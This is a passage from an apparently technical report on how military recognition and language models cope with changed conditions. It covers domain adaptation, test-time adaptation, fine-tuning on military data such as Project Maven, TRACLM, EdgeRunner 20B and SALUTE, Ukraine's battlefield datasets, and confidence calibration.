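Equal proportions do not guarantee success either. In a counterexample from the same paper, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1. But the positive half of each domain now overlaps the negative half of the other, so any classifier's error rates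 on the two domains add up to 100%. A developer who checked only the alignment and the source accuracy would think the method had worked.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy in the target domain rose within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. A developer would need labels from the target domain to stop training at the peak.

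*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the features within each class, so that tanks align with tanks and trucks with trucks, and allowing for changes in class proportions between domains. But without labels from the new domain, the algorithm has to estimate which images show tanks from the model's own predictions.

Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which adversarial alignment brought object detectors only limited gains, because objects occupy a small part of each image and the background dominates the alignment. Training may therefore make sand resemble snow while doing little to align the vehicles. Newer methods also align the regions around possible objects.

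### Learning from the model's own answers

Self-training treats a model's predictions, called pseudo-labels, as labels for the target data. In the basic version described in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025), developers train a model on the labelled source data, use it to label the target data, and then train a new model on both.

Suppose a model trained on desert images labels 1,000 images from a snowy front, half showing tanks and half showing trucks. It labels all the trucks correctly but calls 200 of the tanks trucks. A new model trained on these labels learns from 700 images labeled "truck", 200 of which show tanks.

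The result depends on which tanks the model mislabeled. If the 200 look much like the other 300, most tanks with that appearance have the right label, and a new model that gives similar images the same answer may classify all 500 correctly. This is how self-training can improve on the model that supplied the labels. But if the 200 are the tanks with snow on their turrets, every such tank is labeled "truck" and no example contradicts that label, so the new model will probably repeat the mistake with more confidence. Self-training can therefore correct scattered errors, but it reinforces systematic ones, which a change of terrain or camouflage tends to produce.

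Developers often discard pseudo-labels with low confidence. This removes some mistakes but keeps those made with high confidence. It can also remove more correct labels from some classes than from others. If the model labelled trucks with high confidence but the 300 tanks it got right with low confidence, the new model would train on no correctly labelled tanks in snow.

More recent versions update the pseudo-labels during training. Englert and colleagues describe a common design in which a "teacher" network supplies the labels and a "student" network learns from them. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so one bad batch of data has little effect on the labels. The student must also give the same answers when parts of an image are hidden, which encourages it to use context. Errors can still build up, though more slowly, because the labels still come from the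 model.

### Adapting while the system is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on live data, without access to the original training set. This is attractive for a system on a drone or at a remote camera because it needs no data link or labelling team.

One common method changes how the network normalises its features, which it does by subtracting an average from each and dividing by its spread. The network normally uses the average and spread from training, but the adapted version uses those of the latest batch of images, which can cancel out a change such as fog or a darker lens. Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is highest when every class is equally likely and zero when one class has a probability of 100%. If the model gives an image a 60% chance of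 being a truck and a 40% chance of being a tank, the easiest way to reduce entropy is to raise the 60%, even if the vehicle is a tank.

Both steps work best when each batch contains a mixture of classes. Surveillance footage often shows only one class, as when a drone circles one vehicle or a roadside camera films a convoy. Suppose a feature averages 5 for tanks and 1 for trucks. In an evenly mixed batch the average is 3, so subtracting it leaves tanks at about +2 and trucks at about −2. In a batch of 64 frames of tanks the average is 5, so subtracting it leaves the tanks at about 0, halfway between the two classes. Normalisation has removed the evidence that they are tanks, and reducing entropy then makes the model more confident in whatever it guesses.

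*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) measured this on small photographs that other researchers had damaged with noise, blur and similar effects. Without adaptation, the network misclassified 42.3% of them. Tent reduced the error to 18.8% when the images arrived in random order, but raised it to 76.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together.

The same happened with a more natural stream. A network trained on driving images had an error rate of 12.3% on consecutive frames with artificial rain, and Tent raised it to 39.6%. This is a clear case of negative transfer, because the network would have done better without adaptation. To measure negative transfer, testers must run the network with and without adaptation on the same target data and score both against true labels. An operator who saw only the adapted network's output would not know that turning off adaptation would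 remove more than two-thirds of the errors.

Gong and colleagues' own method keeps a small memory of recent images, balanced across the classes that the model predicts, and adapts to that memory instead of the latest batch. It also corrects the normalisation only for images that differ strongly from the training data. Its error on the damaged photographs was about 20% in either order. On the rainy roads it was 10.9%, slightly below the unadapted network's. However, developers have to build the new normalisation step into the network before training, and many modern networks, including most transformers, lack the kind of step it replaces. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) still lists repetitive batches, uneven classes and accumulating errors as hazards for models that adapt on a live stream.

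Gong and colleagues warn that a model is more exposed to attack if it learns from incoming data. In war, an opponent could supply some of the data it learns from by driving decoys past a camera.

Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) counts a prediction as useless if it misses its deadline. If adaptation makes a system slow enough to skip half its frames, its accuracy on the remaining frames must double to match the unadapted model overall. The paper compares nine methods in 240 tests with different kinds of time pressure. The method that won most often without time limits lost in 211 of them, and no other method won consistently. A drone unit would therefore have to test a method on its own hardware, at its camera's frame rate.

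### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Some of these failures are unavoidable. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, a separate paper from the one with the error bound, considered three assumptions:

- The inputs in the two domains have similar distributions, counting only differences that the available family of classifiers can detect.
- At least one classifier in the family does well in both domains.
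- The right answer for any given input is the same in both domains, as in covariate shift.

They proved that if either the first or the second assumption fails, no algorithm without labels from the target domain is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold.

To see why similarity matters, suppose all the source images show desert and all the target images show snow. A single classifier might classify both perfectly. The third assumption also holds automatically, because no image occurs in both domains and so no image's label can differ between them. But whether a certain white shape is a tank or a truck under a tarpaulin cannot be determined from the desert labels. The available data are consistent with either answer, so an algorithm that guesses correctly in one case will be wrong in the other.

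Similarity between the two domains is not enough unless one classifier works well on both. The family of classifiers used to measure similarity may be too simple to detect an important difference, so domains that contain different inputs with opposite labels can still count as similar. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. These worst cases rule out a general guarantee, but an algorithm may still do well on a particular problem.

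Jhawar and Wang apply the same reasoning to the choice of whether to adapt a model. Their example has three kinds of input, which make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the data. The adapted and unadapted models give opposite answers on the first two kinds. In one possible world adaptation cuts the error from 56% to 25%, and in the other it raises the error from 21% to 53%. Both worlds have the same distribution of inputs, and only the labels differ. If the worlds are equally likely, any rule for choosing between the models without labels will be wrong at least half the time.

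Sometimes the missing information is available but the system has discarded it. Jhawar and Wang tested several test-time adaptation methods on the same images in different orders, either mixed or with similar classes grouped together. The best choice, counting no adaptation as an option, changed with the order in 157 of 270 pairs of streams on one dataset and 33 of 36 on another. A selection rule that used only overall statistics could not detect the difference. On the second dataset, a rule that used eleven simple measures of how the model's outputs changed over time made the best choice in 93% of cases. But on randomly generated streams from the first dataset, tracking the order gave no advantage. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier theory offers no overall guarantee for streams that are unlabelled, changing and correlated over time.

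### Comparisons with plain training

For years, researchers tested adaptation mainly on shifts such as photographs to sketches, and it often did well on them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tried the main methods on eight more realistic problems and found that most did not beat plain training. The table gives results for three of these problems on a scale from 0 to 100. The satellite score is accuracy in the worst region, and the wheat score measures how well a detector finds ears of wheat on new farms.

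| Method | Tumour slides, familiar hospitals | Tumour slides, new hospital | Satellite images | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 90.6 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 50.5 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 86.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 | – |
| Pseudo-labels, updated every batch | 91.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 49.3 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 36.3 | – |

Pseudo-labels slightly improved accuracy at the familiar hospitals but lowered it by 14 points at the new one, so anyone choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data would have picked the one that did worse at the new hospital. Scores at the new hospital varied widely between training runs, by about seven points for plain training, so small differences in those scores mean little.

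The two methods that helped there both avoid changing labels too quickly. Noisy Student, a form of self-training, finishes training one model before using it to label data for the next. SwAV first trains the network on unlabelled images to group different views of the same picture together, then uses only true labels. Both methods rely on randomly altering images, for example by changing their colours, which is harder to do with text. The best satellite score was still far below the 58.7 that plain training reached when the researchers supplied true labels for the extra images.

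Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings with labelled data from a further domain, which an army in a new theatre might lack. Lalou and colleagues compared ways of choosing settings without any target labels. The best one adapts the model to the target domain, labels the target data, adapts back to the source domain and checks the result against the true source labels. Its scores correlated with real accuracy at 0.71, but a model with a nearly perfect score could have a real accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Choosing the settings that gave the most confident predictions was almost useless. Success on one dataset also did not reliably predict success on another. One reweighting method raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 70% but lowered it on Amazon reviews from 70% to 57%.

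Large pre-trained models give plain training a much better starting point, which changes how it compares with adaptation. Englert and colleagues tested this on driving scenes, where a model must label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. With a limited set of simulated training images, adaptation to unlabelled real images added 8 points. With better simulated images it added 2, and with varied real images from other places it added nothing. In the tests with simulated images, adaptation never did worse than plain training, so it may still help an army that has to train largely on simulations.

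Some gains are very large. *DAM* (2025) lists results for a standard test in which models learn from computer-generated objects and then classify real photographs. Plain training scored 46.9%, and SHOT, which adapts without access to the source data, scored 82.4%. But CLIP, a general model trained on captioned web images, scored 87.2% without any adaptation, and a method that combined adaptation with CLIP reached 90.1%. On a collection of office objects, SHOT beat unadapted CLIP, 88.6% to 79.5%. These tests use everyday objects that are common on the web, so CLIP's advantage may not extend to rare military vehicles. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that models like CLIP learned mainly from ordinary colour images and may work poorly on thermal ones.

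Jhawar and Wang (2026) found that not adapting the model was the best of five options in 50% of the settings they tested on one dataset and 46% on the other. They designed those settings to include difficult data streams, so the shares could be different in real use. Never adapting still gave lower accuracy than choosing the best option in each setting, by an average of 5.0 percentage points on the first dataset and 1.9 on the second.

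A small labelled sample would settle many of these choices. If a unit labels 200 randomly chosen images from the new front and runs both versions of the model on them, each measured error rate should be within about seven points of the true rate. That is precise enough to detect a loss as large as the 27 points on the rainy roads, but not a difference of one or two points.

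## Retraining and fine-tuning on military data

With enough labelled data from the place where a model is used, developers can retrain it without having to guess whether a new camera or a new mix of vehicles explains the unfamiliar inputs. But retraining can damage abilities the model already had, and the improvement may not extend beyond the area the data came from.

### Project Maven's first deployment

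Project Maven first used its software in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trial. Just over a week in, after six revisions, it was right about 80% of the time.

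Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the software was flying over "a different environment than it was trained on". The new environment might have more scrub brush, fewer buildings, or animals that certain training videos had not shown. These covariate shifts are fairly mild compared with a move from desert to snow. Shanahan concluded that a team should refine its software in the first five days of any real deployment.

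Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, gave a slightly different account in May 2018. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, he said the first algorithm went to Africa Command, the US headquarters for operations in Africa, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Government Executive puts the trial in the Middle East and spreads the six revisions over about eight days. Both accounts describe a first deployment with six revisions, so they are probably about the same trial, and the revisions could have taken five days of a longer deployment. The locations are harder to reconcile, though Africa would better explain why the scenery was unfamiliar to software trained on Middle Eastern video.

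Floyd also described how the retraining worked. The analysts' screen had a "train AI" button. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, an analyst could press the button to save the video frames just before and after the mistake. People outside the theatre relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the software, and the team sent the new version back, all within about a day. Some of the labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances. With the invented accuracies used earlier (80% on familiar appearances and 30% on new ones), a one-day response would keep average accuracy at about 76% against an opponent who changed appearance every 14 days.

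When analysts use a button to flag a detector's mistakes, they mostly report false alarms, such as a box drawn around a palm tree, because nothing on the screen marks a person the detector missed. Unless analysts also watch the video for objects without boxes, retraining on their reports will probably reduce false alarms more than misses.

The 60% and 80% figures also need some caution because neither article gives the number of objects or explains whether missed ones counted as errors. Neither reports a test of the original software on the later video, so easier footage could account for part of the gain.

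Floyd wanted operators to choose an algorithm for each mission because one tailored to one area "won't be perfect for another area of the world". Maven later had trouble in snow and in the Philippines, which supports his view.

### How new training changes a language model

A language model learns from raw text by predicting each next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 20% gives 1.6. Continued pre-training repeats this process on raw text from the target domain, such as field manuals. Fine-tuning uses examples of the task, often questions with good answers. Many developers then add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give the better of two answers to the same question.

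Each training step slightly changes the model's weights to lower the loss on the new examples. That calculation includes nothing to preserve what the model could do before. When a model loses earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces work on it back to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

A toy model with one adjustable number, w, shows the problem. Suppose its error is w² on the old task and (w − 10)² on the new one, and that w starts at 0, which is ideal for the old task. Training on the new task alone moves w to 10, where the new error is 0 and the old error is 100. Developers can limit the damage through replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. If old examples make up a share r of the mixture, training minimises

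r · w² + (1 − r) · (w − 10)²

and ends at w = 10 × (1 − r). With r at 20%, w ends at 8, the old error is 64 and the new error is 4. The toy model exaggerates the conflict, because a network with billions of adjustable numbers can often find settings that suit both tasks.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) measures learning and forgetting in terms of loss:

learning = loss on the new domain before training − loss on it afterwards

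forgetting = average over the old domains of (loss after training − loss before).

Suppose training on field manuals lowers a model's loss on manuals from 2.3 to 1.6, but raises its loss by 0.1 on ordinary English and by 0.3 on computer code. Learning, the drop in loss on the new domain, is then 0.7, and forgetting, the average rise in loss on the old domains, is 0.2. This average includes only the old domains that were tested.

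According to the paper, forgetting occurs in the numbers a model uses to score tokens that never occur in the new data. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when a training step makes the correct token more likely, it lowers the combined probability of the others. A token that never appears in the manuals is never correct, so training on them tends to push its probability down and never directly pushes it up.

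How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fine-tuning on instructions tends to cause more forgetting than continued pre-training, and that forgetting increases with longer training. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, usually preserves old abilities better but learns the new task less well. *Industrial-Instruction* concludes that developers have to test a model's general knowledge before and after training, because the method alone does not predict how much the model will forget.

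Some models lose almost none of their general ability when retrained on specialist data. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers trained German medical models in eight combinations of size and family, then merged each model's weights with those of the model it came from. In all eight cases, the merged model's average score on general tests matched or exceeded the original model's.

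Replay can be impractical because, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out, most developers of large models keep some or all of their original training data private. The paper instead proposes taking smaller training steps when the loss is high, because large steps on unfamiliar text do the most damage. This reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with accuracy on the new task close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

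Replay also does not make up for introducing specialist text only after pre-training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, models that received the text during their original pre-training kept an advantage at every level of replay tested. An army that starts from a finished civilian model can no longer add military text at that stage.

### TRACLM

During a large US Army experiment in October 2022, analysts at the Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) used an open language model on classified networks and found that it handled Army jargon poorly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how TRAC then collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents, containing over 80 million tokens, and used them to train three generations of a model called TRACLM.

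The aim was to teach TRACLM the meanings of terms such as "Class III" and "Class V", two categories of supplies. A general model of similar size explained them as consumables and repair parts, whereas TRACLM's third version correctly explained them as fuel and ammunition.

The first version answered 31.5% of 577 officer-training questions correctly, the second 57.7% and the third 69.9%. The Army documents don't account for all of this improvement, because each version started from a newer general model. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, rose from 24.2%, about chance, to 61.3%, and Army manuals probably contributed little to that rise. The third version was also trained on about 500,000 questions and answers that a larger model had written from the documents, mixed with 300,000 general ones.

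Ruiz and Sell give no score for the third version's starting model, so forgetting cannot be measured directly. The closest comparison is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general assistant that Mistral built from the same starting model. TRACLM scored about nine points higher than it on both the officer questions and MMLU. This gives no sign of forgetting, but the two models' general training also differed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model of about the same size, scored 72.9% on the officer questions without any Army training. Its three-point lead over TRACLM could be chance, but it suggests that a newer general model can make up for a lack of specialist training.

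TRAC also assembled the test, MilBench. Four of its five military tasks came from an earlier collection by MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an Army project office. The officer questions came from the US Military Academy and from online study guides that contained outdated questions from the Army's staff college.

### EdgeRunner 20B

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes AI for devices without a network connection, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that can run on a good laptop. The training data consisted of 1.6 million questions and answers that other models had generated from military documents and websites. The company then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, at the time one of the strongest commercial models, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort.

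EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven were ties. It did better on infantry and other combat-arms questions at high effort, and on general military knowledge at medium and high effort. It did worse on combat medicine at high effort and on general military knowledge at low effort.

A tie here means only that the test could not distinguish the models, which doesn't show that they are equally good. The cyber test had only 142 questions. EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors on it than GPT-5 at medium effort, but this counted as a tie because the uncertainty was larger than the difference. The general knowledge test is much more informative because it had 5,000 questions. EdgeRunner 20B made 5.4% fewer errors on that test at medium effort. The company published only relative figures, so the error rate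 could have fallen from 30% to 28.4% or from 10% to 9.5%.

The company built all four tests and keeps them hidden for security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask for an audit. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. For the other three tests, the company adapted the software that had generated its training data, and three Army officers checked the results. FitzGerald and colleagues removed test questions that closely matched training questions, but the remaining test questions may still resemble the training questions in style, which would favour their model. The model's three significant wins all came on tests made with the adapted software.

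To check for forgetting, the researchers compared the model with the original gpt-oss-20b on six general tests at the same three levels of effort. Seventeen of the 18 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was school mathematics at low effort, where the fine-tuned model made about 29% more errors. At the usual significance threshold, 18 comparisons would produce about one significant difference by chance.

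The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In otherwise similar runs, a learning rate ten times as high doubled the errors on general military knowledge and more than quadrupled those on combat arms. Fine-tuning on military data can therefore make a model worse even at military questions. A unit that changes its training settings would have to retest the model, as after any other update.

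### SALUTE

Park, In and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after figures in *SALUTE*. They worked at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided 96% of the funding. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 107 million tokens of US doctrine and government publications, with 10 million tokens of ordinary web text as replay. They then fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and ten years of official defence news, together with general instructions, and finished with preference training.

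The table gives scores out of 100 after each stage. The last column averages the scores on the five general tests run on all four versions.

| Version | Defence, multiple choice | Defence, written answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| After continued pre-training | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| After preference training | 86.0 | 64.5 | 63.4 |

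The model gained 14 points on the multiple-choice defence questions and lost about half a point in general ability. Park and colleagues report a slight rise in general ability, to 64.7, but their average for the final model includes a sixth test, on following instructions, that the starting model did not take.

Mixing general instructions into the fine-tuning data (replay) improved results on both the general tests and the defence questions. The average across all six general tests was 61.7 with replay and 56.0 when the researchers used only defence questions. The score on the defence questions was 85.1% with replay and 81.6% without it. In the toy model, by contrast, replay always reduces performance on the new task.

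GPT-5, without special training, answered 92.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, six percentage points more than the adapted model. An army that can use a leading commercial model on its networks may therefore not need to adapt a small model for this kind of question. It has more reason to do so if the software must run on a disconnected laptop.

Another option is retrieval, in which software searches a library of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages with each question. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the model loses nothing it learned earlier, and a clerk can replace an outdated manual in the library at once. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the ordinary assistant version of the model, from 77.3% to 80.9%, but each answer took about four seconds instead of less than half a second. To keep the test fair, Park and colleagues removed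 from the library the passages on which the test questions were based. In normal use the library would include such passages, so retrieval would probably do better.

Training on news data can also correct a model's outdated information. When the researchers asked about a remark by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Qwen3-8B's response disputed the question and named his predecessor, Lloyd Austin. The adapted model answered correctly, but it will also become outdated without regular retraining.

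The test questions were generated the same way as the training questions, but from passages kept out of training. One AI model wrote them and GPT-5 filtered them. Five practitioners from a defence company then checked a sample of 400 and accepted all of them, though a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted. Another AI model graded the written answers. On a sample of 100 questions, its scores agreed fairly well with those of two people with defence experience, and both ranked the adapted model first.

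### Slang, radio speech and intercepted messages

None of these results shows that a model can handle the language used in a war. TRACLM, EdgeRunner 20B and SALUTE were trained mainly on manuals, official websites and press releases, and most of their test questions came from the same kinds of source. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their material is public, in English and largely about the United States, and they do not intend their model for real operations. For four of MilBench's tasks, Ruiz and Sell removed every record with a character outside ASCII, a basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, which excluded any record containing Cyrillic script, Arabic script or emoji.

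Training on doctrine might help a little with the earlier convoy post, because text about how armoured units move might lead a model to interpret twelve "little boxes" heading for a bridge as armoured vehicles. But no US field manual explains Russian soldiers' slang or identifies Shchastia as a town, and training on the manuals cannot restore a word that the speech recogniser has already dropped from a radio transcript.

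Training on doctrine could even make informal language harder for a model. Emoji and colloquial Russian spellings rarely appear in US manuals, so by the reasoning of *A Deafening Silence* they are among the tokens most at risk. The usual tests for forgetting would miss this damage because they also use edited English. A model could keep its score on school mathematics while losing much of its Ukrainian. Nobody in these three projects measured this, so the harm is only a possibility.

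Projects that need a model for everyday speech have generally trained it on everyday speech, as Unit 8200 did with intercepted calls. An army that already has a doctrine-trained model could test it and the version from before that training on the same 500 real messages. The messages would need confirmed meanings so that the army could tell which version was right. If the two versions disagreed about whether a message was harmless in a fifth of cases, a net change of about four percentage points or more in the share judged harmless would be unlikely to be chance.

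### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine runs two platforms for training military AI on combat data. One of them, the Brave1 Dataroom, launched in January 2026 and uses Palantir software. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a collection of ordinary and thermal images of aerial military targets, including Shahed attack drones, for Ukrainian developers who pass a security check. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors.

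On 12 March 2026 Ukraine announced that allies could train models on its battlefield data. The platform was evidently Avengers Labs, not the Dataroom, though some coverage did not name it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) locates the platform at the Center for Innovation and Development of Defense Technologies, which built Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* also refers applicants for Avengers Labs to the government resolution adopted that month. Partners can train models on the platform without direct access to sensitive databases. According to the Ukrainian law firm Asters, the resolution also covers testing and quality assessment.

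Britain's agreement followed on 24 August 2026. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) names three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, in the pilot projects. The system for guarding British bases uses buried fibre-optic cables as a sensor. It is unclear how Ukrainian data contribute to it, because public descriptions of Avengers Labs mention cameras and infrared sensors, and a cable does not record pictures. Britain may later use the data more directly. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source told Janes, a defence publisher, that Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions".

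### From one front to another

The case for transfer is strongest when the same weapon appears in another war. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (Hunder, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iran's Shaheds. A Shahed has much the same outline over the Gulf as over Kyiv, and a camera pointed up at it captures mostly sky, so the terrain matters less. Thermal images may transfer less well, because hot air and bright ground change the contrast between a drone and its background.

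Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian group that helped develop the country's drones, told CEPA, a think tank, that Ukraine has "essentially a universal military dataset". The images come from real sensors and show real vehicles, often damaged or partly hidden, which are hard to simulate. Even where the terrain differs, they could give developers a better starting point than civilian photographs. Ukrainian images of tanks might reduce the number of local images an army needs elsewhere, just as training CLIP on more photographs reduced the number of drawings it needed.

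But Prylypko also said that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of Shahed images from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches. By the same reasoning, the data are of little use to a navy that wants to recognise Chinese destroyers. The data can also go out of date within Ukraine, because Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage that can make a tank unrecognisable to software trained on older images.

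The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Hunder reports that the images come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If 50,000 flights supplied the 5 million frames, each contributed 100 on average, or four seconds of continuous video. Frames from one flight tend to show the same vehicles on the same ground, so the number of distinct scenes may be closer to 50,000 than to 5 million.

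The evidence from other systems is discouraging for recognising ground vehicles. In the radar study, a change of scene alone removed most of the recogniser's accuracy. Maven did better in 2017, when it was right about 60% of the time in its first days away from its training data, but its task was much easier because telling a person from a car takes less detail than telling one vehicle type from another.

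Labels such as "hostile" may transfer worse than images because an ally elsewhere may drive the same type of vehicle, as with the captured tanks. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to identify the type of vehicle and using other evidence to determine whose it is.

Outside Ukraine, the data is therefore best used for a first stage of training, followed by fine-tuning on images from the new theatre. The terms of access make this harder, because the Ukrainian images are not allowed to leave Ukraine's protected system. A British firm that fine-tunes its model at home cannot mix in Ukrainian frames as replay, so the model may forget some of what it learned from them. To limit this, the firm could take smaller training steps or blend the new model's weights with the old one's. It could also bring its own images to the Ukrainian platform and train on both sets there, if the British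 armed forces were willing to share them.

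## Detecting that a model is outside its domain

Before a unit can adapt or retrain a model, it has to notice that the data have changed. The model's labels look the same whether they are right or wrong, so engineers look for other signs that an input is unlike anything in the training data (out of distribution). Low confidence is an unreliable sign, because models are often confident about inputs they were not trained to handle.

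### Why a classifier can be sure and wrong

A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all known classes.

The percentages for the known classes always add up to 100%, so the formula cannot allow for any other kind of object. Suppose a recogniser can only label objects as tanks, trucks or howitzers, and a drone films a combine harvester. If the scores for those classes are 4, −2 and −3 respectively, the recogniser reports a tank with 99.7% confidence. That figure means only that the harvester resembles a tank far more than a truck or a howitzer.

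*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier may label the picture with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, because training did not require it to learn the other features that distinguish an aeroplane.

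A model's confidence can even rise as objects become less like its training data. The last step of most networks multiplies features by fixed weights, so doubling the strength of the features roughly doubles the gap between the classes' raw scores. With two classes, widening that gap from 2 to 4 raises confidence from 88% to 98%. A bulldozer with very prominent tracks could therefore get a higher tank score than any real tank in the training data.

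### Calibration at home and elsewhere

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the identifications it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, testers usually sort predictions into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

sum over bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|.

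The table shows an invented recogniser that gives the same spread of confidence in desert and in snow.

| Confidence band | Share of images | Average confidence | Correct in desert | Correct in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20% | 60% | 58% | 45% |
| 70–90% | 30% | 80% | 81% | 55% |
| 90–100% | 50% | 96% | 95% | 70% |

The calibration error is 1.2 points in desert (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) and 23.5 points in snow.

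A model's confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. A recogniser that reports 60% confidence for every image and is right 60% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence cannot help an analyst choose which images to check. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that the error also depends on where testers draw the confidence bands. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

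Developers can correct poor calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, T, chosen on held-back data. If T is 2, a lead of 4 becomes a lead of 2 and confidence drops from 98% to 88%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

The correction is fitted to the mix of images used to choose T. Suppose that two-thirds of the desert images given 80% confidence are side views, of which the recogniser gets 95% right, and one-third are rear views, of which it gets 50% right. Its overall accuracy on these images is then 80%, which matches its confidence. If the proportions are reversed at a new front, accuracy falls to 65% while confidence stays at 80%, even though the recogniser is as accurate as before on each view.

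Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved that a model stays calibrated under a covariate shift exactly when the average chance of being right at each level of confidence stays the same. A large change in the images therefore does not always worsen calibration, but it often does. In their tests, a classifier calibrated on photographs had a calibration error of 1.5 points on photographs and 56 points on sketches. Two other shifts raised the error from 1.5 to 16 points and from 3.8 to 22.

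*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some newer image models were right more often than their confidence implied on familiar photographs. Blur, noise and similar damage lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so this underconfidence gave the models a margin, and at first the two measures moved closer together. Temperature scaling removed the margin. It cut one model's calibration error on familiar photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but on the most heavily damaged pictures it left another model, EVA, with an error 3.4 points higher than without scaling.

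*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained on eight tasks, which included classifying medical scans and wildlife photographs. Fine-tuning large pre-trained models and averaging several of them gave the best calibration. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so a buyer who tests only on familiar data may reject the model that is better calibrated on shifted data.

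With detectors, testers must also decide when a box counts as correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studied drones that use infrared cameras to look for people, who each fill an average of 0.09% of the image. At that size, a box can sit visibly on the person and still fail the usual overlap rule. Calibration error was highest where people stood out least from the background.

### Scores for a single image

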